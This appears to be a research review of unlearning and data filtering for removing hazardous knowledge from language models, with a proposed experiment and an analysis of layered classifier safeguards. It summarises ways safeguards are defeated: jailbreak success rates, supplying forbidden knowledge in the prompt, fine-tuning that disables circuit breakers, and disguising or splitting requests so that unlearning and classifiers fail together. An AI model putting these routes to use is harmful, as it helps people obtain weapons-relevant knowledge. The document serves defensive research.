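Published work gives a rough idea of how much scores depend on the data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets of harmful requests to pick out the weights that matter for safety, and compared the ten selections. They measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of weights in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one.

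| Method, on Llama-2-7B-Chat | All selected weights or neurons | After removing those that matter for Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, the score used in Constrained Knowledge Unlearning | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, based on weight size and input strength | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron, which selects whole neurons | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The researchers conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their scores understate how much the selections overlap, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in every selection. Ten selections that had 80% of their weights in common, with no other overlap, would score only 0.29. The score of 0.18, measured after removing weights that matter for Alpaca, would fit selections that had about 69% of their weights in common, again with no other overlap.

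Weights that matter only for safety vary more from one dataset to another than weights with several uses. They are also the weights whose marking as knowledge to keep would depend on whether the identification dataset contained refusals, so small changes to its harmful content could have unpredictable effects.

The study doesn't show how much the locked 80% would change with different harmless data. All ten datasets concerned safety, and the SNIP and Wanda selections in its worked comparison were as small as the top 1%. Locked sets of 80% would overlap heavily even by chance, since two chosen at random would share about two thirds of the weights found in either. The free 20% would be a better basis for comparison, because two random sets of that size would share only about 11%.

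### Retain sets: close neighbours or general text?

More researchers have studied the choice of data for retain sets, which protect the model's answers and leave every weight free to change.

Preserving general ability seems to take very few retain examples. *RA$^2$* (2026) reduced a set of 500 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to 25 and repeated them to keep training the same length. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, was 56.6% with all 500 passages, 52.9% with 250 and 56.0% with 25, so it did not decline steadily as the set shrank. Measures of knowledge near the forgotten subject rose in some cases and fell in others.

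Unlearning tends to do the most damage to knowledge close to what the model forgets. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured the distance between the hidden states of retain examples and those of the forget set, and found that the nearest retain examples were damaged most. Its method therefore samples them more often during training. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* also handles closely related examples separately, using two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting less-related examples, and the second limits the harm done to the closely related ones.

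General text works less well than data about neighbouring subjects, though the difference can be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced questions about neighbouring subjects with general Wikipedia data, the score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. The forgetting scores changed by less than 0.01. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compared retain examples near the forget set with examples typical of the retain data. The typical examples preserved general structure but made unlearning less accurate, and combining the two criteria gave results in between.

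"A broader range of knowledge" could therefore mean either more everyday text or chemistry close to the forget set. Adding more everyday text to Alpaca would probably achieve little, because even a small general sample preserves general ability. The chemistry would protect the knowledge that unlearning is most likely to damage, but this is also the knowledge that harmful answers are most likely to rely on.

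A retain set can handle this conflict better than locking can. It can preserve the answer about potassium nitrate in fertiliser while unlearning makes the bomb recipe improbable. Eraser's questions about the things named in harmful answers served this purpose. If the two answers share a weight, locking prevents any change to it, whereas training with a retain set may find a change that affects only the recipe. This favours putting closely related harmless knowledge in the retain set and using the identification dataset for general abilities, although it requires the extra data that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

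### Closeness in wording

Neighbouring data can resemble the forget set in wording as well as in subject. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made Llama 3 forget ten famous people and then tested it on three groups of questions. For J. K. Rowling, one group might include questions about Mark Twain, who had the same profession, and another might include questions about Emma Watson, who acted in films of Rowling's books. The third group had questions worded like those in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

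To find such questions, Chang and Lee replaced names and dates with placeholders and computed

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer question}},$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other. They adjusted four unlearning methods to forget about equally well. In every case, the questions with similar wording suffered most. Questions that resembled the forget set in both wording and subject did even worse.

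The same questions also made the best retain set. They protected other similarly worded questions better than the alternatives did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points with one kind of retain term and 7.35 with the other. They protected the other two groups about as well as questions chosen for those groups did, and sometimes better.

The measure doesn't isolate grammar. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits and have a similarity of 0.88, even though they ask for different kinds of fact. But similarly worded questions tend to ask for the same kind of fact, and the difference persisted when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions. The damage may therefore depend as much on the type of question, such as one about a birth date, as on its exact form.

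Chang and Lee didn't test hazardous knowledge, but their result suggests adding harmless requests with the same wording as the harmful ones to the retain set. Many AdvBench requests are for a tutorial or a set of instructions, so the retain set could include harmless requests such as one for a tutorial on making soap. This might reduce the refusals of harmless questions that often accompany unlearning. Alpaca contains many requests of this sort, which may partly explain why it works reasonably well as an identification dataset.

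Fine-tuning on such data after unlearning may bring back some of what the model forgot. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors, then compared fine-tuning on other facts about those authors with fine-tuning on questions about the names of different authors. Similar wording did more than a shared subject to bring back the forgotten names. A company that later fine-tunes its model on harmless tutorials could likewise undo some of the unlearning, although nobody has shown this for harmful procedures.

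### Questions that belong on both sides

Some questions fit neither the forget set nor the retain set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Doctors use it for this, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also serve as a biological weapon. A developer could reasonably want the model to answer helpfully, even though the words in the question resemble those in a biosecurity forget set.

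BLUR mostly tests a simpler kind of overlap, in which a question the model should answer follows one it should have forgotten. On the hazardous biology and chemistry questions, Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question survived. The score was 0.19 to 0.33 when they asked the harmless question alone, and 0.03 to 0.10 when they asked it after a hazardous one.

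Unlearning may not account for the whole drop. Hu and colleagues compare every reply with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone, but they don't report how well the original model matches that answer when it gets both questions. In their printed example, the original model describes Euler's theorem in quite different words when it gets both, so some of the overlap would have disappeared without any unlearning.

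A second test in BLUR avoids this difficulty. Hu and colleagues took ordinary multiple-choice questions and replaced a wrong option with a term from the forget set, leaving the right answer unchanged. An algebra question, for example, might have the name of a viral enzyme as an option. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy after most of the other methods changed by less than two points. One irrelevant term is apparently enough to trigger RMU's disruption of the hidden states.

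When the retain data is general Wikipedia text, a model can learn to give broken answers to questions that contain hazardous vocabulary, because that text rarely includes harmless questions with such vocabulary. Adding such questions to the retain data could address this directly.

BLUR also gives some evidence on whether ordinary biology text helps preserve hazardous biology knowledge. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on three kinds of text, none of which contained the answers to the test questions. The scores measure how closely the models' replies to hazardous questions matched the original model's after this fine-tuning.

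| Method | After unlearning | Text on related hazards | College biology | Meaningless Latin-style text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |

Retraining on college biology after unlearning restored hazardous answers little more than retraining on meaningless text did. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to include general biology in the data to keep, because it suggests that such material is only weakly connected to the hazardous answers. But the experiment tested retraining after unlearning, and locking might behave differently. Shared wording also raises the scores, so they can rise just because a model stops writing gibberish.

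*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that the retain set determines in practice what the model forgets, since everything outside it is open to change. Existing unlearning methods improved substantially when trained on the paper's dataset, which marks in detail which facts to forget and which to keep. For harmful knowledge, someone would first have to decide where that boundary lies for subjects such as Botox and fertiliser, and no scoring formula can make that decision.

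### An experiment to test the proposal

No published study appears to have varied the identification dataset while keeping the rest of Constrained Knowledge Unlearning the same. Such a study would take a few training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each dataset below would contain the same number of examples.

| Identification dataset | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without any harmful requests | Starting point for the comparisons |
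| The same, with 5% replaced by harmful requests and refusals | Does protecting refusals help or hurt? |
| The same, with 5% replaced by harmful requests and harmful answers | Does harmful content protect harmful answers? |
| The clean version, with half replaced by chemistry, biology and computing | Does wider coverage preserve harmful knowledge? |
| The clean version, with half replaced by wider coverage, and 5% by harmful requests and harmful answers | Do the two changes interact? |

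The layers, forget set, locking rate and stopping threshold would stay fixed. Some datasets might prevent unlearning from reaching the threshold, so the researchers would record the loss at the end of each run. They should repeat every run with several random samples of examples. Runs that lock random weights, and runs that lock weights chosen by two scores, would show whether a better dataset matters as much as a better way of using it.

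Before any training, researchers could compare which weights are free under each dataset. Weights that are free only when the harmful answers are absent may hold the harmful content that Li and colleagues think their method protects. Unlocking only these weights, in a run that otherwise used the contaminated dataset, would test that explanation directly. Unlocking an equal number of randomly chosen weights instead would serve as a control.

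The attack success rate alone wouldn't be enough, since it could fall just because the model refused more often. The researchers would also need to count the replies that still gave correct harmful information, check how often the model refused harmless questions, and ask it about harmless uses of the same materials. A relearning test on independent hazardous facts would help show whether any improvement came from removing knowledge or only suppressing it.

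If Li and colleagues are right, the model should give more correct harmful replies after unlearning with the dataset that contains harmful answers than with the clean one. If wider coverage protects facts that have both harmless and harmful uses, the dataset with more chemistry should lead to better answers about fertiliser, but also to more usable detail in the replies to successful attacks. Evolved prompts would be the best attack to use, because 34 of 520 succeeded against the published model. Even if all the requests were independent, a fall to 20 would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance in a single comparison. The suffix attack on AdvExtent succeeds so rarely that even a real improvement would probably be too small to detect.

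## Can any choice of data bring the remainder to zero?

A better identification dataset might lower the number of successful evolved prompts from 34 to 20 or 10. But there is a general argument that no dataset could lower it to zero while leaving the model useful. The model could assemble a harmful answer from harmless knowledge, or deduce a forgotten fact from facts it kept. If it could do neither, a user could put the missing information in the prompt.

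### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with a toy example and no experiments. A model has learned what ears, eyes and tails are, and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. It has also learned that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer forbids any discussion of tigers and perfectly removes the concept from the model. A user can then explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's concept of a zebra.

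Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about the forgotten subject, then with a suitable explanation added to the prompt,

$$\hat{M}(\text{explanation} + x) \approx M(x).$$

This also works on a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training. No unlearning method can remove more than that, so even perfect unlearning would leave the problem. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filtering to be imperfect too, because a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Even a refusal can help an attacker by confirming that a particular recipe is dangerous.

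In the paper's more serious example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the right properties, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. Anyone can tell a model what a bomb is, but deriving a working procedure from general chemistry is much harder. The paper gives no evidence that a model could do it, although this part of the argument gets stronger as models get better at reasoning.

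If the model can search for the information, the user doesn't have to supply it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents, which can come from a source as ordinary as Wikipedia. Every model gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the answer. The models behaved most safely when the documents were irrelevant, so a long prompt alone did not cause the harmful answers.

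### Deducing a forgotten fact

Suppose unlearning removes from a model the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider a fact deeply unlearned only when nobody can deduce it from what the model retains.

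They invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They trained four language models on the facts, then tried to make each model forget one relationship at a time, using 55 different targets. There are usually several ways to block every deduction of a target. If $U^*$ is a smallest set of facts whose removal does this (one with nothing to spare), and $U$ is the set the model actually lost, the score for deep unlearning is

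$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. The table shows accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. "Who's Harry Potter" uses a similar copy to adjust next-token probabilities.

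| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even the best result, 0.77, means losing roughly 160 of the 700 facts to remove one. The threshold is also lenient. By definition, any recall below 1 leaves some way to deduce the target, so a model with a recall of 0.8 still fails Wu and colleagues' test.

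Families are an extreme case, because almost every family relationship follows from several others. Preventing anyone from deducing one fact could require removing more than ten facts. The score also counts any fact that someone could deduce in principle, whether or not the model deduces it.

A follow-up, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, uses facts about Harry Potter that the models had already learned. It tries adding to the forget set either all the supporting facts or only a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every known chain of reasoning to the target. Facts the model is more confident about have higher weights. With gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B, removing all the supporting facts broke every chain, but the scores for nearby knowledge and for reasoning fell to zero. The minimum cut kept nearby knowledge at 0.905, but its score for breaking the chains was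 only 0.69, compared with 0.55 when the forget set contained only the targets.

The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen3.5-27B, the average score for breaking the chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which is still far fewer than the number of facts in a hazardous field. The score may have fallen because the search missed more of the chains.

### Common facts and hard-won details

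The argument is strong when a harmful answer is only a few steps from common knowledge, as in the family example, and for harms that need no special knowledge, such as persuasive lies.

It is much weaker for technical details that people discovered by trial and error. A textbook may explain why a process works without giving the temperature, concentration or order of steps needed in practice. People found these by experiment, and a model can't reliably deduce them from general principles. Errors also accumulate. If a procedure needs ten such inferences and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time, and a novice couldn't tell which steps were wrong.

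With the right data, unlearning could in principle remove nearly all details like these. The best test is to train a model from scratch without the relevant text.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from WMDP's biosecurity forget set. A small classifier then decided whether to remove each training document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and skipped the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version had no classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, a little over 8% of the main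 training data.

When O'Brien and colleagues compared the probabilities of full answers to WMDP questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models gave fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model but more than models with circuit breakers. Filtering did not noticeably reduce abilities outside biology.

The filtered models had a larger advantage under later training. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing time.

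The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without the model. A company running a chat service could use this weakness to give trusted biologists access to a database of hazardous facts while withholding it from everyone else.

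Researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data to teach the models wrong answers. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These models were not chat models, so the experiment doesn't show how often a jailbreak would get a harmful reply. Filtering also seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

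### Finer filters and suppression during pretraining

Filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. A harmless document can also contain a few useful sentences about a forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages.

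Their solution is to filter individual tokens from the training data. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. Restoring medical performance took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use both defences.

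In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text it then took for a model with about a billion parameters to match an unfiltered one.

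| Training | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 |

The RMU and gradient-ascent runs use similar forget sets, so the difference between their results comes from the timing and method of training rather than the choice of documents. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi's result seems to conflict with the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, which may be because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which could improve partly because the model learns how such articles are written, whereas answering questions about rare facts requires more than that.

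Models trained on DNA and proteins also provide evidence against filtering. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, harmful knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of a model such as Evo 2 after developers leave dangerous pathogens out of its training data, and common techniques can recover it. Related organisms share much of their biology, so the harmless data may contain much of what the filter was meant to exclude.

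### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

Filtering requires a new pretraining run and a label for every document. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection with less training and labeling. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

Lee and colleagues began with small models trained on English and Korean. They trained one of these to imitate a teacher model that had never seen Korean, and the two models' outputs became almost identical. The imitating model still relearned Korean much faster than its teacher, so matching outputs didn't show that the knowledge was gone. A student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. When the teacher was instead an ordinary unlearned model, a student that started from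 random weights was much harder to retrain than the teacher.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model disappears. More damage made the model harder to retrain but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, it was as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost and with labels for only 0.01% of the data.

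The results were weaker on WMDP. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 became more resistant to relearning, but its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and some existing methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Sixty percent of the cost of pretraining is a lot of money for a large chat model, but developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost. Distillation can only leave out capabilities the teacher doesn't reveal, so the student could learn any harmful answers the teacher still gives. In the arithmetic experiments, a teacher that still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems produced a less resistant student than one that answered 1.3%.

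### What developers rely on in 2026

Leading developers appear to make little use of unlearning in the safeguards they describe for their 2026 models. They put more emphasis on classifiers that check requests and replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having high capability in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted to each model. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful content in its training data, but this evidently leaves a lot of biology knowledge in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* rates the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology and biosecurity benchmarks when OpenAI's biology filters are switched off.

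Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with the same weights, so any knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in Mythos 5 is also in Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards against misuse in these subjects. Anthropic has also experimented with removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The most accurate classifier it tested was too expensive to run on all the data, so the company used a smaller one that was nearly as accurate.

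Some developers have done less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Companies are difficult to compare because their reports often omit how much data they filtered (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### Adding a second safeguard

A classifier on the model's replies can stop some of the harmful answers that remain after unlearning. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

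$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model gives it}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it} \mid \text{model gives it}).$$

The last term is the classifier's error rate on the answers that got past unlearning, which may be much higher than its overall error rate. Suppose that attacks on the unlearned model succeed 7% of the time. On the same requests, the classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers that the original model gives. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.35% of attacks will get through. But suppose also that one request in ten is cleverly disguised, and that the disguise works against both safeguards:

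| Requests | Share of all requests | Model gives a harmful answer | Classifier misses it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 10% | 61% | 41% | 25% |
| Others | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 7% | 5% | 2.5% |

The true rate is then 2.5%, about seven times the estimate. The rate would be 5% in the worst case, when the classifier misses only answers that the unlearned model also gives.

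An unlearned model and a classifier are likely to fail on some of the same requests, because many unlearned models, like classifiers, seem to depend on recognising that a text is harmful. Both can fail when a user hides the purpose of a request or splits it into innocent parts, and both will struggle with requests like the one for a chemical sprayer. Attackers make shared failures more likely because they keep looking for prompts that defeat every safeguard at once.

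Safeguards combine better when they have different weaknesses. Filtering and circuit breakers worked well together in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments because filtering resists fine-tuning, while circuit breakers resist attacks that supply harmful information in the prompt. The attack that defeated both used fine-tuning to disable the circuit breakers and the prompt to supply the information that filtering had removed.

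Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the request. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors hired through outside vendors to give feedback on its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a single setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so anyone reviewing the conversations afterwards had to return to the raw transcripts. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing.

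Anthropic supplements its classifiers with other measures, including rewards for people who report jailbreaks and a process for responding quickly to new ones. It says its real-time defences greatly increase the time and skill an attacker needs, which is a more realistic aim than reducing the success rate of attacks to zero.

To measure how much a classifier adds to unlearning, researchers would have to run it on the answers that the model still gives after unlearning. For Constrained Knowledge Unlearning, those would be the replies to the 34 evolved prompts that succeeded on AdvBench. If all 34 replies were harmful and the classifier missed 5% of them, about two would reach the user. If it missed 41%, as in the disguised group above, about 14 would.
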